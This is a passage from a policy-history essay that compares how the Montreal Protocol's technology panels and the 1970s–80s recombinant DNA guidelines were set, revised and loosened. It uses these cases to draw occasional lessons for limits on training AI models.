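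- The members' expertise overlaps, but their interests differ enough that they expose each other's partisan claims.
- The members have a strong private interest in the work, but competition among them is not so fierce that they spend their time manoeuvring for advantage.

The panel's own failures are the best evidence for the last condition. When firms thought they could still block further controls, they sent few serious participants and the reports were weak. When a finding could make or ruin a particular company, experts withheld information. Rivals racing to build the same AI models might well withhold information too.

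Parson also compares the panel with the IPCC's work on ways to cut greenhouse gases, which at the time had attracted very few experts from private companies. His account would predict this, because most emitters faced no serious limit. But the IPCC also relied on large teams of academics and officials, organised around broad topics, with slow rounds of government review. So the comparison can't separate the effect of a threatened limit from the effect of a better-designed committee.

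### Scattered knowledge and blocked discovery

The panel dealt with scattered knowledge by bringing in the people who had it. Much of what they knew, such as why a foam made with a different gas comes out brittle, would have been hard to put in a report to a ministry. An engineer in the room can explain why a proposal would fail, or suggest a change that would make it work. The working groups did not need to turn all this knowledge into the statistics that Hayek distrusted, because the parties only had to know roughly how fast each use could shrink. Individual firms still decided how to make the cuts.

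The groups also produced knowledge that none of their members had at the start. As members tested known options and tried new ones, they found reductions beyond those the treaty required, then went back to their industries and persuaded others to adopt them. Parson argues that assessing technology can change the technology being assessed in this way, whereas reviewing atmospheric science does not change the atmosphere.

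The ozone case tells us less about blocked discovery than it may seem to. The limit on CFCs encouraged firms to find ways to do without them. It did not prevent scientists from learning whether CFCs were dangerous, because they could still study the ozone layer and decades' worth of the chemicals were already in the air. The ozone panels therefore did not face the problem that worries critics, where the forbidden activity is itself the experiment, as they say of training stronger AI models.

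### Counting patents and articles

Dugoua looked in US patents and scientific articles for evidence that the treaty had set off a search for CFC substitutes, focusing on 14 molecules that specialists had identified as the best candidates. A rise after 1987 would prove little by itself, because chemical research might have been growing anyway. Dugoua therefore compared these molecules with chemicals that the treaty did not affect, taken from a US list of hazardous air pollutants that includes benzene and formaldehyde. Industry uses these chemicals in many of the same ways, but they are unrelated to ozone depletion.

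The main method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Dugoua's comparison group was the 28 pollutants whose earlier trends were closest to those of the CFC substitutes. Before 1987, an average substitute appeared in about 5 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400%. Scientific articles, which Dugoua tracked until 1995, increased by more than 500%.

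These figures count some documents more than once, since about 40% of the patents mention several of the molecules. A second method avoids this by treating all 14 molecules as a single unit and comparing them with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of pollutants chosen to match their record before the treaty. The estimated effect falls to about 84 extra patents and 49 extra articles a year, or increases of roughly 135% and 180%. These smaller estimates are probably safer to quote.

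Many firms besides the old CFC makers worked on the substitutes. Of the 566 firms that patented on them after 1987, 87% had never patented on them before, and these newcomers accounted for 43% of the patents. DuPont and Allied, both large US chemical companies, were still by far the most active. A limit that left firms free to find their own way to comply seems to have drawn in many people whom no panel would have thought to ask.

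Patent counts are a rough measure of useful invention, and the estimate covers everything that followed the signing, including the tighter limits of 1990 and 1992 and the national laws that enforced them. It does not isolate the effect of the panels. In March 1988, soon after the signing, scientists attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, so companies might have responded to public alarm instead of the treaty. Dugoua checked this with six substitutes that had only industrial uses, such as precision cleaning, which consumers never see. Patents on almost all of them also rose sharply, which makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation, though firms could also have been reacting to the prospect of national bans.

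### Did the substitutes come first?

In a rival account, the technology came before the treaty. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement for its CFCs in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. The company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives immediately before and after the Montreal signing. On this reading, DuPont backed regulation because it had substitutes to sell, and governments could act because industry had alternatives to CFCs. The article also plays down public pressure, citing a US poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems.

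Dugoua's monthly counts show that patenting climbed gradually after the treaty was signed, with no initial rush. Patents mentioning HFC-134a went from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. If firms had already finished developing substitutes, there should have been a rush, because several companies were working on the same molecules and each had good reason to file before its competitors. DuPont and Allied did file a few patents within weeks of the signing that others later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some technologies.

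The two sides are partly talking about different things, since a known molecule is not necessarily a usable refrigerant. Chemists had known of many of these molecules for decades, and factories already made one of them, HCFC-22, on a large scale. But even when a molecule had the right boiling point, firms still had to check that it wasn't poisonous, find a cheap way to make it, and redesign equipment around it. Lubricants, for instance, became an important category of substitute patents only after 1987.

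So substitutes were not ready in 1987, but everyone knew where to look for them, and that made a 50% cut a reasonable gamble for governments and tolerable for industry. The political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Dialogue Earth quotes, called it "a chicken-and-egg situation", because substitutes depended on regulation, which itself depended on at least the promise of substitutes. In Dugoua's similar explanation of the later cuts, a modest but binding limit pushed firms to innovate, which lowered the expected cost of the next limit, and governments could then agree to cuts they had rejected a few years before. This gives some encouragement to anyone who wants to start with a weak rule and strengthen it, provided that a plausible alternative to the restricted activity has already been identified.

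### Did science drive the policy?

*Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann 2018) disputes the claim, often made by participants in the negotiations, that governments acted because scientists agreed. The Ozone Trends Panel did not report a worldwide decline in ozone until after governments had signed the treaty, and even then its members had not agreed on the cause.

Grundmann gives more weight to commercial interests. US producers complained that the US ban on CFC sprays had put them at a disadvantage against European competitors, who could still sell into that market. An international limit would bind those competitors too. This may explain why US producers began to reconsider their opposition in 1986 while European ones went on citing scientific uncertainty. It also helped that there were few firms to persuade, since five companies in four countries dominated world production.

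This argument is persuasive about 1987, when negotiators had only a theory and an unexplained ozone hole, but less so about the revisions. By 1990 scientists had tied the hole to chlorine, and the technology panel had reported that deep cuts were feasible. Commercial rivalry might explain why American firms wanted a common limit, but it doesn't explain well why governments replaced a 50% cut with a total phase-out so soon.

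Grundmann argues more generally that ozone depletion was a "tame" problem, meaning that people could say what a solution would look like and recognise it when they saw it. Once governments had decided to control the chemicals, the remaining work was largely technical, and experts could tell them how to do it. He calls climate change "wicked" because people disagree about what would count as success and every remedy starts a new political argument. If he is right, the panels worked well partly because the parties had already agreed on the goal, which experts could not choose for them. A panel with the same membership rules might achieve much less where governments still disagree about the goal.

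### Methyl bromide

The panel's hardest case was methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40% of the world total, and about half of the US amount went on Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would cut their use in steps, to 30% of the 1991 level in 2003 and to zero in 2005, except for critical uses.

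The technology panel formed a committee on methyl bromide in its usual way, except that the producers were members from the beginning. The companies that made CFCs could hope to sell the replacements, but the methyl bromide producers had no alternative to sell, so every substitute the committee approved would reduce their sales. In 1989 the panel's leaders had expected CFC makers to obstruct the work, and they met no such obstruction after letting those companies in, but they did meet it from the methyl bromide producers.

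In 1995 most of the committee thought a 50% cut by 2001 was feasible, but some members thought countries could eliminate the gas by then and others thought they could cut only a few percent. So wide a range gave negotiators very little guidance. By 1998 the committee had concluded that alternatives existed for 95% of uses, but both sides were already using its divisions to attack its credibility.

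The exemption rules made matters worse. An essential use of CFCs had to serve health, safety or the functioning of society, but a critical use of methyl bromide did not. The requesting government had to find that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and that doing without the gas would cause "significant market disruption". A threat to the profits of one region's strawberry growers could count as such a disruption.

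The committee reported in 2003 that alternatives were viable for strawberries and tomatoes. The US government responded with research from particular growing areas, including economic work partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission. Some of this research probably described local conditions fairly, since soils, pests and weather vary from farm to farm. Hayek said a central body would miss this sort of knowledge. But it also came from people who stood to lose money, and the committee had no equally well-informed growers with the opposite interest to check it.

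When other governments resisted the US request for an exemption at their 2003 meeting, the US delegation warned that a refusal could break up the domestic coalition that supported the treaty. The parties had to hold an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 to deal with exemptions. They later raised the US allowance for 2005 to about 9,400 tonnes, or 37% of the 1991 baseline, according to the campaign group Pesticide Action Network's *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004). That allowance was larger than the whole 2003 limit, although use was supposed to end in 2005. The group puts requests from all countries for 2005 at 14,000 tonnes, almost 70% of which came from the United States.

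UNEP's *Annex II*, the official list for 2005, shows that the parties had moved from setting national totals to setting amounts for specific uses. It gives Australia 67 tonnes of fumigant for strawberry fields and 6.15 tonnes for consumer packs of rice, and it gives Belgium 0.18 tonnes for chicory. An international body was now deciding how much fumigant Belgian chicory growers needed, and it depended on the Belgian government for most of the facts.

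The panel has since tightened its conflict-of-interest rules. UNEP now publishes declarations in which members of the panel and its committees state who employs them and what they work on. Disclosure makes bias easier to spot, but producers still need some other reason to want a substitute to work.

Parson's account fits the methyl bromide case, except that a binding phase-out date, in place from 1997, did not make these firms cooperate. They had good reason to think they could get around it, and they had nothing to gain if the search for alternatives succeeded.

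The methyl bromide exemptions did shrink as growers took up alternatives. For 2007, the United States asked for 29% of its baseline and the parties authorised 26.4%. The EPA then allowed only 24.4%, or about 6,231 tonnes, according to an agency notice reprinted by SeedQuest, a seed-industry news site. In *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*, the EPA reported a request of 19.5% for 2009, four years after the gas was due to be phased out.

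## How were the recombinant DNA rules loosened?

Within months of issuing their rules on recombinant DNA, US officials had to ask whether the rules had become too strict, a question that the governments negotiating the ozone limits almost never faced. The officials took two and a half years to make their first revision, then changed the rules about every three months. By July 1981 they had exempted most of the research the rules once covered.

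### The technique and the worry

Besides their chromosome, many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* explains how scientists use these loops to move genes between species. They take plasmids out of bacteria, cut them open with an enzyme, and mix them with DNA from another organism cut in the same way. Some of the loops close again with a piece of foreign DNA inside. The scientists then put these loops back into bacteria, and each time a bacterium divides, both new cells get a copy.

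The foreign DNA is usually one gene or less, among thousands of the bacterium's own, so the modified organism is still almost entirely a bacterium. But a single gene could make it dangerous if that gene produced a toxin or came from a virus that causes tumours.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join genes from one such virus, SV40, to other DNA and put the result into *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues, then postponed that part of the work. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, tells the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

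A new enzyme soon made cutting and joining DNA much easier. In June 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire learned that a team had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. The attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to do it.

In July 1974, Berg's committee publicly asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international conference.

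### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met for three and a half days at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Several wanted fewer restrictions. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had helped launch the pause but now wanted to end it without setting detailed categories of risk. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that the conference's recommendations would harden into law.

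The scientists had very little evidence about the hazards, and the restrictions could have kept them from gathering more. As Fredrickson points out, the experiments they considered most hazardous were the ones they would eventually need to do to find out how hazardous the work was. Critics of AI limits likewise complain that restrictions block discovery. The British biologist Sydney Brenner promoted a partial solution to this problem, which was to use bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists could then do many of the experiments and learn from them while keeping the risk of an escape low.

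Specialists in infection already had some of the knowledge that molecular biologists lacked at the start. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that they had too little. Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that K-12, the strain of E. coli most used in laboratories, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The conference moved too fast for the participants to do much with this evidence.

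On the last morning, the organisers asked for a vote on a provisional statement they had spent the night writing. One scientist protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording, but only four or five people voted against it. The statement allowed most experiments to resume if researchers used safeguards matched to the supposed risk, and kept some on hold. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

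### The guidelines of June 1976

NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar statement, according to the Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They assigned each type of experiment a containment level, which combined physical safeguards in the laboratory with biological weaknesses in the organism. There were four grades of physical containment:

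- P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory of the sort every hospital has.
- P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations.
- P3 required air to flow inwards, so that the whole laboratory worked like a giant fume hood.
- P4 confined all work to airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through built-in gloves.

The rules set three grades of biological containment for work with E. coli. EK1 meant the standard K-12 strain with approved plasmids or viruses. EK2 meant a version that scientists had weakened further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. EK3 meant an EK2 version whose weakness scientists had also confirmed in animals or people.

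*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) sets out the containment that different experiments required. A "shotgun" experiment, which used a mixture of fragments from all of an organism's DNA, required P2 and EK2 if the DNA came from a frog or a fish, and P3 and EK2 if it came from a bird. DNA from humans and other primates required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, because primate tissue might harbour viruses that infect people. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so anyone who wanted to do these primate experiments needed one of the few P4 laboratories.

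NIH banned some experiments for the time being, however good the laboratory:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms or from certain tumour viruses
- deliberately copying genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making plant diseases more severe or able to infect more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes a drug resistance they were not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a useful drug less effective
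- growing more than 10 litres of an organism known to make a harmful product, unless the committee allowed an exception

The rules did ease automatically in one case. A researcher who had purified a DNA fragment to 99% and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes could lower either physical or biological containment by one grade. This was a small relaxation condition, meaning a stated condition under which a limit eases. It rewarded researchers for finding out what was in their samples, but it applied only to that fragment and could not correct a containment level that NIH had set too high for a whole class of experiments.

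To correct such mistakes, NIH relied on a general promise to set containment high at first, lower it only when there was substantial new information, and review the guidelines at least once a year.

### Two and a half years without a revision

Fredrickson admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough specialists in infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. NIH had promised frequent revisions but had written no procedure for making them, and it had not given itself discretion to make even minor changes. The rules stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science advanced.

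Fredrickson had left out a formal revision procedure partly on purpose. He feared that copying the elaborate procedures of regulatory agencies would make the guidelines too rigid to keep up with new information. But the omission made the guidelines harder to revise, because opponents of the research could contest each step of a process that nobody had settled. They concentrated on that process rather than on the biology.

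The revision took two years. The advisory committee began work in January 1977. In June specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not make K-12 dangerous. NIH published a complete rewrite in September and held a two-day hearing in December. Critics there challenged some of the containment levels, so NIH called further meetings on viruses and plant diseases. Then the health department, to which NIH belongs, looked closely at the legal issues. A second draft, published in July 1978 with an environmental assessment and an explanation of each decision, ran to 136 pages. It drew 170 written responses and led to another hearing in September. NIH issued the new guidelines on 22 December 1978, and they took effect on 2 January 1979.

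Other pressures added to the delay. Federal law requires agencies to assess the environmental effects of major actions, a process Congress had designed for projects like dams, not laboratory research. NIH filed its final statement on the 1976 guidelines in October 1977, when it was already trying to replace them. One group had sued to stop the research altogether, and members of Congress had introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate it, some with heavy penalties.

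NIH had also made itself a bottleneck. Scientists distrusted their own universities' committees and preferred to have NIH interpret the rules, so they had to wait for its approval before making any change to a project under way.

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, blames the lack of an agreed procedure for revising the guidelines more than the strictness of the first rules. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he suggests that without such a procedure, any proposed change could look like a violation of a permanent code. He still thinks Asilomar and the guidelines together delayed the research by two or three years at most.

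Here the rules were not revised, even though the people in charge wanted to change them and had the expertise to do it. NIH had promised a review every year but had no procedure for making revisions, and the promise did not get the rules changed. The ozone negotiators avoided this problem by writing a revision procedure into their treaty.

### The procedure added in December 1978

The new guidelines lowered containment for most types of experiment and exempted the ones NIH considered least hazardous. The National Library of Medicine's note to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary* describes the requirements for K-12 as "greatly eased". But Talbot, who was an official at NIH, thinks the most important change may have been the procedure for making further changes:

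1. Anyone can propose a revision to NIH.
2. NIH publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before a meeting of the advisory committee, and invites comments.
3. The committee debates the proposal and the comments in public, and members of the public can speak.
4. The committee votes on whether to recommend the change.
5. The director of NIH makes the final decision and publishes it. From June 1981 the head of one of NIH's institutes did this instead.

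The health department also changed the makeup of the committee, which had begun in 1975 as a group of 14 scientists. It expanded the committee to 25 voting members and required at least six of them to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health. This made it harder for critics to say that biologists were making the rules for themselves.

Talbot lists 13 official notices of changes between April 1979 and August 1982. The procedure was much faster than the ozone treaty's because a single official could approve a change. The same official could also reject a change that the committee wanted. Somebody had to ask for each change, whereas the ozone treaty relied on scheduled assessments. Researchers found the rules a nuisance, so plenty of people asked for looser ones.

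### From P4 to exemption in five years

The table shows how the main versions of the guidelines treated one experiment, inserting mixed fragments of human DNA into K-12. The information on general changes comes mostly from *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress.

| Version | General change | Human DNA in K-12 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | First guidelines | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 if anyone developed an EK3 system |
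| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, some exemptions, and a revision procedure | Much easier containment, as for K-12 work in general |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some K-12 experiments | Many K-12 researchers now had to notify only a local committee, not NIH |
| November 1980 | Lower physical containment for work with other host cells, and simpler notification | Little further change |
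| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 and a few other hosts | Exempt |
| April 1982 | Simpler guidelines, with prior review for certain experiments only | Still exempt |

About 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so once NIH exempted the strain in July 1981, the guidelines no longer applied to most of the research, although they were still many pages long. Representatives of the local biosafety committees had requested the exemption. Universities had set up these committees to apply the rules, so the committees knew how the rules worked in practice.

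In April 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed going further and turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Their proposal would have lowered physical containment for most experiments but kept the list of banned ones. A working group decided that the guidelines should stay mandatory. Baltimore then offered a compromise, which the advisory committee modified and published in December. This version replaced the bans with advice against copying toxin genes or spreading drug resistance to organisms that lacked it.

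Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group, published an alternative three days later. It simplified the rules but kept them mandatory for every institution with NIH funding and still required prior review of certain experiments. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for Gottesman's version, and NIH put it into effect in April. Walters writes that Fredrickson and the committee's chairman had wanted to keep some oversight partly because it reassured the public and policymakers. The officials had loosened the guidelines until most researchers hardly noticed them, but they did not abolish them, even though the 1978 version allowed them to do so once the guidelines were no longer needed.

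In June 1982 the committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because it thought the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered this.

### Guidelines, not a treaty

No treaty required any of this. The guidelines bound scientists through their NIH grants, and other federal agencies that funded research adopted the same rules. A government explanation of patent rules, *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, stated that the guidelines had no legal effect on private research in the United States or on any research abroad. Congress passed none of the bills that would have extended the guidelines to companies.

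NIH did act on its threat to funding at least once. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in California, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorisation, and NIH restricted his existing grants and his chances of new ones for three years.

Companies mostly complied anyway. By 1983, 51 of them had registered a biosafety committee with NIH. Several voluntarily asked NIH for permission to work with more than 10 litres of culture, because they needed larger volumes to make products such as human insulin and interferon, and NIH approved those requests. Companies had good reason to cooperate, since a public accident could have revived the bills in Congress.

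A few American cities and states made the guidelines compulsory. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied whether to allow it. The board's members, who included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, knew nothing about recombinant DNA at the start. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

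### The British system

Britain wrote its own rules at about the same time. Russell (1984), in *The International Politics and Operational Control of Potentially Dangerous Technology*, describes a system with two bodies. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, whose members included scientists and representatives of employers and trade unions, examined proposed experiments and advised on containment. The Health and Safety Executive, a government inspectorate, could visit any laboratory and take legal action under existing workplace safety law. It had to inspect a laboratory before work could begin in the two highest of the four containment categories.

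This covered industry as well as universities, so Britain did not need a new act of parliament to do what Congress had failed to do in the United States. Companies complained that they might lose trade secrets or patent rights by disclosing their plans. The group compromised by having members with competing interests leave the room when a sensitive proposal came up.

Fredrickson contrasts the long American code with the British approach, which set minimum rules and let them develop from one decision to the next, much as judges develop the common law. The British report did not ban any experiment outright. A system that decides cases individually depends less on formal revision, because advisers can apply what they learn to the next case. But it is harder for outsiders to follow, and the British group met in private, while the American committee met in public.

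Britain eventually rewrote its scheme. In November 1978, a month before the first American revision, the advisory group published a proposal in *Nature* for a new method of assessing risk and asked for comments. The method would estimate the risk of each experiment numerically where possible, and Britain later adopted it. According to *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, a 1984 chapter from the US Office of Technology Assessment, other countries classified an experiment by where the DNA came from and how dangerous the host organism was, but Britain assessed how likely the resulting organism was to survive and do harm. As a result, producing insulin or interferon required less containment in Britain than in the United States.

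This history gives some support to Postrel's case for competing sets of rules. Each country wrote its own, so anyone could compare them and see that Britain used a different test of risk and reached a different conclusion about insulin. If a treaty had imposed the American classification everywhere in 1976, nobody could have made that comparison, and NIH's two-year struggle to revise its guidelines would have delayed every country.

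### How other countries followed

When NIH (1976) announced its guidelines, it expected laboratories in other countries to adopt them, and many did, in modified form. Russell, who looked at some 32 states and 11 international organisations, describes the American and British systems as the models others borrowed from. By the early 1980s West Germany, France, Switzerland and Japan all had similar guidelines and had relaxed them in stages. Walters writes that the industrialised countries relaxed their rules "roughly in parallel".

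No international body had the power to set or loosen these rules. A liaison committee of the European Science Foundation, an association of research organisations, recommended that scientists sending recombinant material abroad ask for assurances that the recipient would follow safeguards like the American or British ones. The European Economic Community recommended that researchers notify a national authority, usually before starting work. In April 1979 Britain's Royal Society and a committee of the International Council of Scientific Unions held a conference in Kent. Russell calls it an attempt by many scientists to undo what they had started at Asilomar, and notes that most of those invited already agreed with each other.

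Countries loosened their rules at around the same time mainly because the same scientists advised many governments and most countries followed the American lead. Commercial rivalry probably also contributed. In 1979 a British parliamentary committee worried that strict controls would put the country's researchers at a disadvantage, and some feared that international firms would move their research elsewhere. Once the United States had relaxed its rules, other governments had to justify keeping stricter ones to their own laboratories.

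These pressures all pushed towards looser rules. They can explain how countries relaxed their rules together without a treaty, but they give little reason to think countries could have kept a strict limit the same way, because each would have gained by relaxing it first.

Japan was slower to loosen its rules. In 1983 it still required government permission for any work with more than 20 litres of culture, and only six companies had obtained it. It also placed much tighter limits than other countries did on which organisms scientists could use. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be holding back commercially promising research, though it expected the Japanese government to drop the permission requirement for large volumes that summer.

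## Was it evidence that loosened the recombinant DNA rules?

Evidence only partly explains why the rules were loosened. NIH first relaxed them in December 1978, but the best-known experiments on the risks were not published until March 1979. Until then NIH relied mostly on infection specialists, who drew on what they already knew about one strain of bacteria. The historian Susan Wright argues that the technical questions were never really settled, and that the rules changed because governments, companies and scientists wanted them to.

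### The Falmouth workshop

In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met molecular biologists at Falmouth to consider whether recombinant DNA could turn the laboratory strain K-12 into the cause of an epidemic. The strain came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. After half a century in laboratories, it could no longer establish itself in the human gut, and it caused no known disease. To start an epidemic, it would need several new abilities at once, such as surviving digestion, clinging to the gut wall and spreading to the next person. Most experiments added a single gene or less, and the participants concluded that this would not make K-12 an epidemic organism.

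The argument was not new. Fredrickson notes that one Asilomar working group had already made similar calculations, so at the start the knowledge was scattered more than it was missing.

The agreement also covered only what K-12 itself might become. Plasmids can move between bacteria, and the gut contains many hardier species that might pick one up. The workshop raised questions about such transfers that researchers had still not answered at the end of 1979.

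### The polyoma test and the lawsuit

Many scientists worried most about tumour viruses. A gut bacterium carrying the DNA of such a virus might infect animals or people in a way the virus alone could not. NIH decided to test this with polyoma, a virus that causes cancer in mice. Researchers would put the virus's DNA into bacteria, expose mice to them and see whether the mice became infected. Mice catch polyoma from tiny doses, so a negative result would be meaningful evidence against the risk.

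The guidelines made this experiment difficult because they required a P4 laboratory, the strictest kind. In 1977 Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that two new P4 facilities were "almost ready", one in a sealed white trailer behind barbed wire at NIH and the other in former germ-warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The researchers had to wait for these facilities before they could find out whether the work needed such strict containment. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

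A lawsuit then added to the delay. According to the court's opinion in *Mack v. Califano* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1978), a lawyer for an infant living in Frederick, the town next to Fort Detrick, asked a federal court on 31 May 1977 to stop the experiment. He argued that even a minute escape would threaten life and health, and that the government's own guidelines prohibited the work. In July the two sides agreed to suspend the case until NIH finished its environmental impact statement, which became final on 28 November.

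On 23 February 1978 the judge refused to block the experiment. He found that NIH had taken the legally required "hard look" at environmental consequences, and that none of the plaintiff's sworn statements established that harm was likely. The government said those statements wrongly assumed that the researchers would use ordinary E. coli. The judge added that an injunction would delay important scientific information.

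This is the clearest example of blocked discovery in the history of the guidelines, because the disputed experiment was itself a safety test. But the guidelines only made the test slow and expensive. The lawsuit against it, which was pending for almost nine months, relied on environmental law. Even if rule-makers exempt safety research from their own limits, lawsuits under other laws can still delay it.

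### What happened to the animals

The researchers inserted the polyoma DNA into two carriers, plasmids and phages (viruses that infect bacteria). They gave mice the resulting bacteria, phages or purified DNA. The plasmid combinations caused no infections. Phages carrying two copies of the viral DNA were at least ten million times less infectious than polyoma itself.

The two copies matter because polyoma DNA is a closed loop, which scientists have to cut open to insert. A single copy is then trapped between stretches of foreign DNA, but if two copies lie end to end, a cell can splice out one complete loop. This arrangement therefore gave the virus its best chance of escaping from the carrier.

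*Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reports the same team's tests of the viral DNA without any bacteria. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. Mice that swallowed the DNA did not become infected, even at roughly a thousand times the dose that worked by injection. The virus therefore loses most of its ability to infect when it loses its protein coat. If the figures from the two studies are comparable, packing the DNA into a phage reduced that ability at least another hundredfold.

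The hamster results were less comforting, because they showed that a test for infection can miss a risk of cancer. About 10% of newborn hamsters developed tumours after an injection of intact viral DNA. When the team cut the DNA at one particular point before injecting it, the same amount caused tumours in 50% of them, even though the cut made the DNA about five times less infectious in mice.

Scientists disagreed about what the polyoma work meant. Supporters of looser rules took it as a worst case that had turned out to be mild. Two critics, Rosenberg and Simon, argued in *Nature* that December that the results were a sign of risk. The experiments involved only one virus and a few carriers, so they could not show that every combination was safe.

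### How long the disabled bacteria survived

The guidelines depended on weakened bacteria dying if they got out. In the polyoma case, the government told the court that its EK2 bacteria would not survive a trip through an animal's intestines. One group of researchers tested a similar claim by trying to colonise rats and mice with chi 1776, the best-known of the disabled strains. The animals had no gut bacteria of their own, which should have made colonisation easy. Every attempt failed, and for up to two months afterwards the researchers could not grow the strain from the animals' faeces or tissues.

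But those bacteria lacked the recombinant plasmid they would carry in a real experiment. In a 1980 paper, Stuart Levy and colleagues compared how long the disabled strain lasted in the gut with and without a plasmid. It lasted longer with the plasmid, even though a plasmid is extra DNA that the cell has to copy. A safety test on the strain without a plasmid would therefore have made the bacteria look more fragile than they were in use.

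Levy's result does not contradict the main conclusion from Falmouth, since bacteria that survive a few extra days are still far from causing an epidemic. It matters because surviving bacteria have more time to pass a plasmid on. By late 1979, researchers had not tested transfer to the anaerobes, the oxygen-avoiding species that make up most of the bacteria in the human gut. They also had not done a test proposed at a conference that August, which would measure survival and transfer using ordinary, healthy E. coli. If healthy bacteria did not pass plasmids on, people could be more confident that weakened ones would not.

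In September 1979 NIH's advisory committee voted to exempt K-12 work. One member thought the gaps were serious enough to stop this further relaxation, and in December he asked Fredrickson to reconsider. He cited Levy's early findings and other studies in which E. coli had survived longer than expected in sewage plants, in the air and on laboratory benches. He also complained that each exemption led to pressure for another. NIH did not grant the full exemption until July 1981.

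### Susan Wright's case

*Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016), a 1990s essay that the publisher later put online, compares how controls rose and fell in the United States and Britain. Wright argues that the dispute ended through "the exertion of social interests", not because anyone resolved the technical problems. She lists the interests of governments, multinational companies, genetic engineering firms, scientists and sections of the public. In her view, large uncertainties remained throughout, so officials could not have decided what to do from the science alone.

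Wright's sources include much evidence of pressure. The *Washington Post* reported in November 1976, five months after the guidelines came out, that the drug industry wanted them changed. Officials from the health department met the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association in October 1978, two months before the first revision, and again in May 1979. She also cites a letter about the Falmouth workshop that Sherwood Gorbach, who edited its proceedings, sent to Fredrickson on 14 July 1977. Ten days later the *New York Times* ran an item headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The proceedings, in which readers could check how far the experts agreed, came out in 1978, well after members of Congress had heard the reassuring news.

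Wright's most damaging evidence is the transcript of a 1976 NIH meeting where scientists planned the tumour-virus test. The environmental writer Donella Meadows described it in a column for Grist. The scientists discussed whether to put the viral DNA into bacteria that were likely to thrive in the test animals, which would have been the true worst case. One thought that using known pathogens made more sense scientifically but was the wrong choice politically. Another said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology, and I think we have to consider both". They chose weakened bacteria for the test instead.

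This shows that politics influenced the design of the test, but how much that matters depends on what the test was for. The guidelines required weakened bacteria for this kind of work, so testing those bacteria was a fair way to find out whether permitted research was dangerous. It could not show that recombinant DNA was harmless in general. Meadows reports that this form of research was nonetheless called "perfectly safe" at a 1979 NIH press conference, which went well beyond the evidence.

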